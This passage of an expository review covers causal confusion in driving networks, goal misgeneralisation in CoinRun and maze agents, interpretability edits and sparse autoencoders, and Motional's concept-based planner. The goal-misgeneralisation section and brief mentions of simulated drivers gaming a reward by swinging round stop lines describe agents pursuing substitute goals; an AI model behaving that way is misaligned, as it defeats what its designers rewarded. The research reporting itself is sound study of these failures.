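The recordings alone are not enough to tell which subset of features is right, so the researchers intervened. They picked a graph, let the network act for one episode using only the features in that graph, and recorded the total reward. After each episode they fitted a score that adds up the weights of the features in a graph, then drew the next graph at random, favouring those with high scores. Features that tended to appear in poor episodes lost weight, and the search gradually dropped them. If an expert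 was available, the researchers could instead collect the situations where the graphs led to the most different actions and ask what the expert would do.

On the two control problems, the search kept the true causes and dropped the previous action after tens of episodes. A rival method, which trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot. In Pong and UpNDown, the search performed as well as a network that had never seen the number on the screen, and in Enduro it clearly improved performance. Asking the expert worked on the control problems but not on the Atari games.

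The method has several limits for repairing a car. It needs a list of separate features, which a camera image does not provide. For the games, the researchers had another network compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed the inputs of the hill problem, the result fell from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert answers (higher is better). The search also lets wrong policies act, which is acceptable in a game but not on a street. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, thought it needed too much computation for driving because the number of graphs grows exponentially. The scoring step partly avoids this problem by giving each feature its own weight instead of trying every graph. De Haan and colleagues left realistic driving to future work.

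### Cars that may have misread the light

If the inertia explanation is right, a stuck car is responding to its own speed. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) found in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* that some stuck cars may have a different problem.

Their network has two stages. The first takes the image, the car's speed and its last steering, throttle and brake values, and learns to predict whether the car should stop for a light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The second uses that prediction to set the steering and pedals. The researchers trained the network on ten hours of Codevilla and colleagues' data, used the same eight-second criterion for inertia, and compared it with a single-stage version that had no stop-or-go prediction. In the training town's familiar weather, the two-stage network reduced inertia failures from 17 to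 1 per cent on empty streets and from 16 to 6 per cent in dense traffic. In unfamiliar weather, it reduced them from 40 to 8 per cent on empty streets and from 22 to 4 per cent in dense traffic.

The single-stage network had the most trouble on empty streets. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that in traffic the movement of other vehicles can get a stuck car moving, whereas on an empty street the traffic light is the only cue that changes.

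The researchers then inspected 50 episodes in which a car still got stuck at a traffic light. They made a heat map from the attention weights. To find out how the network had interpreted the brightest patch, they compared the network's internal description of that patch, a list of numbers, with the descriptions they had stored for patches in a set of training images. They then checked what the most similar patches showed.

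When the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56 per cent of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18 per cent, a vehicle in 3 per cent and none of the three in 23 per cent. In the failures that Cultrera and colleagues illustrate, the network attended to the green lamp, but its internal description of the lamp resembled those of red ones. If that is why the cars waited, they need better vision, and changing how the network uses the car's speed would not help.

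The sample is small, and it is unclear what the percentages count. Three per cent of 50 episodes is one and a half, so they must count something other than episodes, perhaps frames or matches. The 50 episodes also show the inertia that remained in a network designed specifically to prevent it, so the percentages are weak evidence about the cars of Codevilla and colleagues, where the speed shortcut may have caused most of the failures. It would also help to know how often the closest matches are red when a car sets off correctly. Cultrera and colleagues show one such crossing, in which all the matches were green.

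A counterfactual test could distinguish the two explanations. An engineer could change a stuck car's speed input from zero to 5 km/h and leave the image unchanged. If the car then accelerated, the zero speed input had been keeping it still. If it accelerated only after the engineer replaced the lamp with a clearer green one, the network had misread the light.

These tests are harder to interpret in a queue. Li, Chan and Chen (2020) ran such tests on recorded videos in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, removing one road user at a time. They point out that when a car waits behind another at a red light, it may stay stopped even if the car in front is removed. They evaluated their method on stops for congestion, crossing vehicles and pedestrians, and on swerves around parked cars, but not on stops for red lights.

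### What the remedies cost

Codevilla and colleagues tried to fix inertia by also training the part of the network that processes the image to estimate the car's speed from it. This should make the network detect free road, curves and the state of the lights, and so depend less on the speed input. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

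Cultrera and colleagues think that this remedy overcompensates. In their comparison for regular traffic in unfamiliar weather, 17 per cent of the speed-predicting network's runs ended in a collision with a vehicle, against 3 per cent for their own network. On empty streets in the unfamiliar town and weather, the speed-predicting network violated 64 per cent of the traffic lights, against 52 per cent for theirs. The speed-predicting network still completed more of these runs, 90 per cent against 84, because running a red light ends a run only if a collision follows. A car that never stops at a red light cannot get stuck there when the light turns green, so some of the success in these tests may come from ignoring the light.

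A network that accelerates more readily gets stuck less often but crashes more often. Samsami and colleagues measured both failures on 100 simulated trips in each of two towns, counting a car as stuck if it barely moved for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

| Method | Stuck, training town | Collided, training town | Stuck, second town | Collided, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
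| Earlier imitation method | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Samsami and colleagues' method | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| The same, with mixed-up features | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The last version had few collisions because its cars were usually standing still. The full method both got stuck and crashed less often than the earlier imitation method in both towns. It compresses a drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers and keeps those whose past values help to predict the car's speed. It kept two, which mainly describe the surrounding cars, especially those in front, so the method is a more refined version of the follow-the-leader rule. Samsami and colleagues left out the state of the traffic lights because in their busy towns there was usually a car ahead near the lights. Their error rate did not include red-light violations, so it would not show what happens when the car is first in line.

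Another remedy is to hide the traces of past actions. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used it before the inertia problem had a name. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of human driving. A separate perception system supplied the network's input as top-down drawings of the road, the lights and other road users. One drawing showed the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots.

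Bansal and colleagues warn that a network can use such a trail to continue whatever the car was already doing. It may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down. This rule works on the recordings because the human driver has usually begun to brake. When the network drives, the trail records the network's own actions, and since the network has not begun to brake, the car never stops. To prevent this, the researchers removed the trail, except for the current position, from half of the training examples.

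Bansal and colleagues also removed stretches in which the car stood still for a long time. They do not explain why, but one benefit may be that departures make up a larger share of the stationary frames. If engineers cut each 30-second stop to its last three seconds, the share rises from one frame in 300 to one in 30, and "stay" is right only 96.67 per cent of the time. Every version of the network they compared had both measures, so their tests do not show how much either one contributed. De Haan and colleagues tested a similar random hiding of inputs. It helped on the control problems, though less than their search did, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown.

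Hiding information also makes the car drive worse, because a driver needs to know how fast the car is going. When Cultrera and colleagues replaced the car's state with random numbers, its success rate in regular traffic fell from 90 to 50 per cent, even in the town and weather used for training.

Bansal and colleagues also gave the network examples of driving that had gone slightly wrong. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to swerve. Penalties for collisions and for leaving the road taught it to avoid both. In a simulated test with 20 variations, the version trained by imitation alone never recovered from a displaced start, while the final version always did. However,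 the altered examples mainly correct drift, which isn't the problem when a car stays put at a green light. The technique also depends on the drawn input, since altering raw camera images in the same way would be difficult.

In 20 simulated scenes, the final network stopped when the drawing contained a stop sign and drove on when the researchers left the sign out, so it responded to the right cue in at least one respect. But Waymo did not conclude that more recordings would be enough. In The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human driving*, Waymo's researchers argue that building a causal model of driving requires knowing what the expert was reacting to. At the time, the company's planner was still mostly rule-based.

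Closed-loop training addresses the problem more directly. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) cites RAD, a system that uses reinforcement learning in a simulated reconstruction of real scenes, with special rewards to teach the policy cause and effect. If the rewards include one for progress, a car that never moves off at a green light loses points on every trip. But the designers have to get the rewards right, as shown by the simulated drivers that swung into the oncoming lane to avoid a stop line.

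Learning from an expert's corrections does not require rewards, but someone has to decide when the expert steps in. In *TakeAD* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues let a trained network drive in a simulator, and a rule-based program with perfect information took over for two seconds when it detected a collision risk or when its steering differed too much from the network's. The researchers trained the network first to copy these corrections and then to prefer them to its own choices. They report a driving score 12.5 per cent higher than the previous best method's. The program would not take over from a car waiting at a green light on a clear, straight road, because the car is not about to hit anything and both steering angles are near zero.

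### Why average error is a poor guide

Engineers often evaluate driving networks by the average distance between the predicted path and the path the human took, over many recorded moments. Bansal and colleagues compared their plain imitation network with the final version on 10,000 recorded examples. The plain network had the smaller error, although the final version had driven far better in the closed-loop tests.

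Part of the reason is that the recording corrects the car after every mistake, as in the example of the departing driver. The average error also gives equal weight to each moment. While the light is red, a prediction of "no movement" is almost exactly right, so long waits lower the average, and the few moments after the light turns green barely raise it. A network that never sets off can therefore have a lower average error than one that sets off correctly but drives slightly left of the human's path.

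Cultrera and colleagues trained their network several times and compared each version's error on recordings with its success rate in closed-loop driving. If the two tests agreed perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because lower error would go with more success. The correlation was −0.64, and networks whose error differed by only 0.0001 could differ by 20 percentage points in success. When the researchers added random noise to the car's state during training, the correlation strengthened to −0.92. The noise makes the network depend less on receiving the exact speeds and pedal positions that a human driver would have produced.

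### Whether current models still do it

Recent papers still describe the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) treats over-reliance on the car's own state as a form of causal confusion. It attributes the problem to designs that combine this state with the camera information too early, which lets the planner ignore the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models can reach competitive scores using only the car's own state and the route. These papers show that the conditions for inertia persist, but not how often current models get stuck.

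The most direct evidence concerns vision-language-action models, which pass camera images through a language model and output a path. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring fault in which such a model "stops well but cannot resume". They say that the usual average error does not reveal the fault. They blame it on the rarity of cars starting from rest in the training data, the same imbalance that Codevilla and colleagues found seven years earlier.

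The researchers made rare moments count for more in training. An example receives a higher weight, up to a maximum of 15, if the recorded car is braking hard, or if it is stationary and accelerates steadily within the next few seconds. At the maximum weight, the 100 departures in the frame count above would make up 4.8 per cent of the total, up from 0.33 per cent. The researchers also trained the model to output the colour of the relevant light and the position of the stop line, using labels from the car's existing perception system, so the model learns that system's mistakes too.

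On recorded drives, the predicted path overshot the stop line at a red light in 6.8 per cent of cases, down from 7.3 per cent. Near traffic lights, the path's average error three seconds ahead fell by about a tenth, from 27.4 to 24.7 centimetres. But false stops at green lights rose by about a fifth, from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the increase seems to come from training the model to report the lights, since doing only that raised the rate to 4.0 per cent. Because the researchers tested on recordings, the figures do not show how many of the cars that falsely stopped would eventually have moved off.

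## A game agent and a driving model explained by changing their internal signals

An engineer can change a stuck car's speed input from zero to 5 km/h, but researchers can also change the numbers that the network computes between its input and its action. They guess what one of these internal signals stands for, overwrite it, and check whether the behaviour changes as they expected, which gives them evidence about how the network produces that behaviour. They have tried this on a simulated mouse in a maze and on networks that choose a car's path. The mouse comes from a set of experiments on how agents learn the wrong goal, and the simplest of those agents collects coins.

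### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

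Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward as written, as the simulated drivers did by swinging round the stop line. The coin agent lost a reward that its designers had specified correctly. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward, as the lamp rule and the follow-the-leader rule both fit the same rush-hour recordings.

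The average score can hide the problem, because a character running to the right often touches the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, as a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

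The researchers controlled the training levels, so they could test the training cause directly. They trained a series of agents and varied the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. With a share of just 2 per cent, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but spread the training coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. These experiments give stronger evidence about a training cause than the inertia studies do, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause.

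It does not show why the agents learned to run right when both goals earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal that uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. A substitute can also persist when it no longer fits the training data perfectly. In a maze game, the researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, and the mouse kept going there when they moved the cheese. They also trained other agents with the cheese scattered over increasingly large regions around the corner, and these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

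### Finding out which wrong goal it was

The agent might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to run to the right, since every training level ended in a tall wall next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so the wall was not its goal.

The agent has a second part, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, these estimates help show which actions worked out better than expected. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no noticeable difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, while the part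 that chooses actions kept the character running. The two parts had trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for it, so an engineer could not have relied on the critic's estimates to identify the agent's goal.

A heat map of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared more important, and could not tell from the map whether the coin also mattered.

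Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation depends on telling a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. They compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward $R$, and the other as a device that applies a fixed rule $d$ to whatever it observes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

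Here $\eta$ is the weight that each reward or rule has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new situation but $p_{\text{agent}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{device}}$. The researchers tested this on paths they generated themselves in a small grid. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so it could not be applied directly to a car.

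### Eleven signals that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks inside one of these maze agents. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

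The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model raised this accuracy to 82.4 per cent using three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was longer. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even though the mouse has to walk round walls. The researchers are less confident about this effect, because the distances tend to rise and fall together.

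To find the mechanism, they examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 feature maps, or channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. In 11 of the channels, they saw a pattern of strong values that moved when the cheese moved.

They tested their guess by swapping signals between mazes. They ran the network on mazes A and B, copied B's values for the 11 channels into the run on A, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If it is in different places, the mouse should behave as if A's cheese were where B's is. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places and 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The guess was therefore mostly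 right, but the 11 per cent shows that the channels also carry something else.

The researchers then edited a single number. They set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the network's probability $p_i$ for each of the $n$ steps on the direct path to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

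$$P = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

For four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, $P$ is about 0.78. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per step, not the share of successful trips. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a direct path of ten steps in about 3 per cent of attempts.

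### What the edits left unexplained

Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's position. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route between the starting point and the top right corner.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting the vector during a run usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there when added but did not keep it away when subtracted. The cheese vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular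 location, not a general interest in cheese.

The swaps also had a weaker effect on average than the results at the forks suggest. The researchers measured the change in the network's action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes. Swapping the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels, picked at random as a control, changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese channels do respond to the cheese's position, but even the same-place swap, which should have been harmless, affected behaviour more than swapping random channels did. The researchers say the effect is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

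Setting a signal to +5.5, a value chosen because it works, shows that the signal can steer the mouse. Swapping in values from another maze comes closer to showing what the signal does in normal use, because the network produced those values itself. Neither intervention explains how the network weighs the cheese against the corner when it picks a route, which is what an engineer would most want to know about the failure.

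### Splitting a driving model's signal into features

Mini and colleagues could find the cheese channels by eye because each grid had the same layout as the maze. Driving networks are harder to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to store than it has units, so it stores each feature as a combination of units, or direction. Overwriting one unit then alters several features at once. When Li and colleagues overwrote a whole block of units, blanking out their simulated car's top-down summary of the scene, the car drove much worse, but this did not show which part of the summary mattered.

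Dictionary learning is meant to separate the features. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied it to GTRS and iPad, two driving models that score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

The researchers left the driving model unchanged and recorded $x$, the list of numbers that it computes for each candidate path just before scoring. They then trained a small additional network, a sparse autoencoder, in which:

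1. an encoder turns $x$ into a list of feature strengths;
2. a filter keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, which gives a mostly empty list $z$;
3. a decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a list of numbers fixed after training, and adds up the results.

The table of all the directions, $D$, is the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so that the sum comes as close as possible to the original signal:

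$$\min \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \lVert x_p - D z_p \rVert^2, \qquad z_p \text{ has at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

A small extra term revives features that have stopped responding. The limit on $k$ matters when a signal has more than one possible description. For example, suppose the signal is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The signal equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. If $k$ is 1, only the last description is possible, and it is readable if the third direction happens to mean "car ahead".

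The objective rewards short, accurate descriptions without any reference to cars or lights, and researchers hope that these descriptions will also make sense to people. Motzkus and Bernhard tried a dozen versions and chose one with 256 features, up to 64 of them active at once. Larger dictionaries tended to preserve the model's driving better, but they spread simple facts, such as the car's speed, over many features. The researchers also feared that large dictionaries would memorise individual drives, because the NAVSIM recordings include many scenes from the same drive.

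### Naming the features and tying them to the path

New features have only numbers, so Motzkus and Bernhard named them mainly by collecting the scenes in which each one was strongest and looking for what those scenes had in common. They also grouped features that tended to be active together, and made heat maps showing which parts of the camera image contributed to a feature. Some groups corresponded to junctions and lane markings, others to following another vehicle or driving on a straight road. Feature 162 responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Features 191 and 170 both responded to the car in front, apparently at two different moments, because the model receives two camera frames side by side.

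In the scene with the yellow markings, feature 162 was strongly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. To measure how much each feature $i$ affected each output $h$ of the model, the researchers first made a quick estimate:

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

This multiplies the sensitivity of the output $f_h$ to the feature by the difference between the feature's strength and its average $\bar z_i$. If the sensitivity is 0.2, the strength is 3 and the average is 1, the feature adds roughly 0.4 to the output. The researchers then replaced the strength of each of the most promising features with its average, recorded how much the output changed, and discarded the links that had little effect.

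Motzkus and Bernhard found that the features for "car ahead" influenced all the outputs, including the one for traffic lights. Feature 58, which responds to a vehicle close in front, clearly affected the traffic-light score. They attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front has often stopped at a junction or a light. This is evidence that part of the follow-the-leader rule exists inside a current driving model. It does not show that the car would follow another through a red light, because the researchers measured the effect on a score and did not report a test with a lead car that ignores the signal. The traffic-light output is also hard to interpret, because it gives the top score when there is no traffic light.

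The researchers also found something they had not been looking for. Removing the rear camera from iPad's input changed none of the features, so the model apparently did not use that camera.

### Switching off three features

To improve the driving, Motzkus and Bernhard looked for features that lowered several outputs at once. Feature 177 did this, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and tested the model again on NAVSIM, where 1 is the best possible score.

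| Measure | With the dictionary inserted | With three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.4963 | 0.5926 |
| Progress | 0.6378 | 0.5378 |
| Enough time to avoid a collision | 0.9004 | 0.9667 |
| No collision at fault | 0.9179 | 0.9722 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.7457 | 0.8754 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.8943 | 0.9645 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The fault was that the model favoured risky paths that covered more ground but might leave the lane or the road. With the three features off, it chose more moderate paths and made less progress. This repair did not address the separate shortcut from the car ahead to the traffic-light score. That score hardly changed because it had almost no room to improve.

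The gain of 0.096 in the overall score overstates the benefit. GTRS scored 0.524 before the researchers inserted the dictionary, so the improvement over the original model is 0.069, or about 13 per cent. Inserting a different dictionary, with 1,024 features, raised the score to 0.552 without switching any features off. The choice of dictionary alone can therefore change the score by several hundredths, although switching off the three features had a larger effect.

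Motzkus and Bernhard do not report the effect of switching off three random features, a control like the one Mini and colleagues used for the maze. They also do not say what feature 177 stands for. They chose it for its effect on the outputs, so they made the model drive better on the benchmark without identifying the cue for the risky driving. An engineer still cannot predict where the unmodified model would take such a risk, or tell what in training caused it.

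### How far such features can be trusted

The dictionary in these tests reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in the model's signal, but inserting it lowered the driving score by about 5 per cent. The missing half per cent evidently included information that the model needed for driving, and an explanation in terms of features leaves that information out.

Accurate reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial signals, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four leading autoencoder designs all explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which uses the same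 filter as the driving dictionary, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent, but the researchers had set it to the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

Most of the features the autoencoders missed were rare. In a driving model, these could include features for setting off when a light turns green.

Korznikov and colleagues then made autoencoders with parts that could learn little or nothing. In one version, the dictionary directions started at random and could turn by no more than about 37 degrees during training. In other versions, the researchers fixed the random directions or the random encoder completely. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The main results were:

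| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the signal | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing the features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features matching known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for the driving study because it concerns interventions. If an autoencoder with partly random components can also support precise edits, a successful edit does not prove that a feature is a natural unit of the network's computation. The partly random autoencoders still learned something because their other parts were trained normally, so the results are stronger evidence against the usual tests than against dictionary learning itself. Nobody has shown that the same results would hold for a driving model.

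Korznikov and colleagues also summarise criticisms from 2025 that autoencoders can misrepresent a model's computations, generalise poorly from one task to another, and do worse than expected in practical uses. An autoencoder's results also depend on its random starting values, so two engineers who analyse the same car could end up with different lists of features.

The names given to features are another source of error. Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that not every feature corresponds to a clear concept, and that heat maps can mislead about features such as lighting or weather. A name based on the scenes that activate a feature most strongly may fit its ordinary activity poorly. If those scenes all show a white van, an engineer might call the feature "white van" even though it responds to any large pale surface.

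In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) checked their features more directly. Their model uses one camera, and they trained dictionaries on the list of numbers in which it combines the image with the route instruction and the car's recent motion. By grouping the features, they recovered the route instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The instruction was one of the model's inputs, which makes this result less impressive. They therefore ran 9,000 images with different instructions and motions. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features directly and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. About two thirds came from the route instruction and the car's motion alone.

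They then used an image editor to alter traffic lights, stop signs and other details without changing the other inputs, and found features that responded consistently. This is better evidence for a feature's name than a collection of similar scenes. Raising or lowering single features also changed the path's position, curvature and braking steadily and predictably. Finally, they trained a small add-on that used the features to correct the model's choice of path. It reduced the selection error by 3.44 per cent and did better than an equivalent add-on without the features. The driving study by Motzkus and Bernhard lacks this kind of comparison with a simple alternative.

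Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoid the separate dictionary by making the driving network itself easier to interpret. During training, they reward its feature maps for highlighting different parts of the image. In the CARLA simulator, the model committed fewer infractions than the version without the reward. An engineer sees the network's own feature maps, so no information is lost in a reconstruction, but the maps have the same limits as other heat maps. Engineers can instead test a network for concepts chosen in advance. These concepts already have names, but the test can miss a cue that nobody listed.

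## Motional's test car and the concepts behind its unexplained stops

A test car from Motional, a robotaxi developer, sometimes stopped for reasons its safety driver guessed wrongly. Motional engineers and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a version of the car's planner that computes its choices from named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and shows the concepts on a screen during the drive. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and three tests on a real car. *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026, with different studies of whether the explanations help people.

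Motional relies on a different planner for its current cars. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's two senior authors, describes the planner in the study as an earlier experimental version that drove competitively but had notable gaps. The researchers wanted those gaps so that they would have something to explain.

### How the original planner chooses a path

The planner belongs to a line of work that Motional's engineers began with DriveIRL. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveIRL as the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning. This method works out a reward that would favour recorded behaviour, instead of using one written by designers. DriveIRL proposes a varied set of paths, removes unsafe ones with a simple safety filter, and scores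 the rest with a learned model.

Kenny and colleagues trained their planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. It does not receive camera images. A separate perception system first turns the sensor data into a symbolic description $s$ of the car, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder $H$ compresses $s$ into a list of numbers, $h$.
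2. A trajectory generator $G$ proposes $k$ candidate paths, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$.
3. A second encoder $E$ combines the scene with each path and produces another list of numbers, $z_i$, for path $i$.
4. A final layer $R$ turns each $z_i$ into a single score $r_i$, which is higher the more closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.

The car follows the path with the highest score:

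$$r_i = R\big(E(h, \tau_i)\big), \qquad \hat\tau = \tau_{\hat\imath}, \quad \hat\imath = \arg\max_{i} \, r_i$$

Suppose the planner gives a score of 0.9 to a path that stops and 0.7 to a path that continues. An engineer who reads the records can see that the stopping path scored higher. The reason is somewhere in the two lists of numbers $z_i$, but nobody assigned those numbers a meaning.

### Replacing the last layer

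Kenny and colleagues took their solution from concept-bottleneck models. Such a network first estimates how strongly each item on a fixed list of human concepts applies, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. People choose and label the concepts before training, whereas dictionary learning produces unnamed features that researchers have to interpret afterwards.

The researchers call their version a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. They removed the last layer $R$ and put two layers in its place. The first, a concept classifier $C$, converts $z_i$ into a list $c_i$ with one entry for each concept. The second, a new reward layer $R'$, computes the path's score from that list:

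$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i), \qquad \hat\imath = \arg\max_{i} \, r'_i$$

The entries in $c_i$ are raw scores that can be any number, positive or negative. The software converts them into percentages and shows the driver those for the chosen path on the screen. The conversion can use a softmax, which divides 100 per cent among the concepts so that a rise in one lowers the others, or a sigmoid, which converts each score separately. An illustration in the paper shows 72 per cent for "close to another vehicle", 35 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 12 per cent for "close to cyclist", which add up to more than 100.

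During this second round of training, the researchers froze $H$, $G$ and $E$, so the scene summary, the candidate paths and the lists $z_i$ remained exactly as before. They trained only $C$ and $R'$, both at once but towards different goals. The classifier had to match labels that described the type of scenario. The reward layer had to pick the path that the original planner would have picked, so its teacher was the old planner and not a human driver. If $b$ is the original planner's choice, the penalty in its usual form is

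$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{r'_b}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{r'_i}}$$

If three candidate paths score 2, 1 and 0, the fraction is about 0.67 when the original planner chose the first path and about 0.09 when it chose the third. The penalties are 0.41 and 2.41, so training corrects the new layer most strongly when it would have chosen a different path from the original planner.

The two planners differed by less than 1 per cent on every measure in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. Inserting a dictionary into the GTRS driving model, described in the previous section, lowered its score by about 5 per cent, although the models and benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, a University of Virginia thesis, Peng also added concept-bottleneck layers to an already trained driving model and reported similar or better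 accuracy.

Motional's planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, but it was slightly weak at starting from a stop. Codevilla and colleagues' cars had the same weakness, but it was much more severe.

### How often the labels are right

Kenny and colleagues tested the concept classifier on scenes held back from training. In the 2024 version, its mean accuracy was 54 per cent. Its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, was 23 per cent, and its recall, the share of true cases it found, was 77 per cent.

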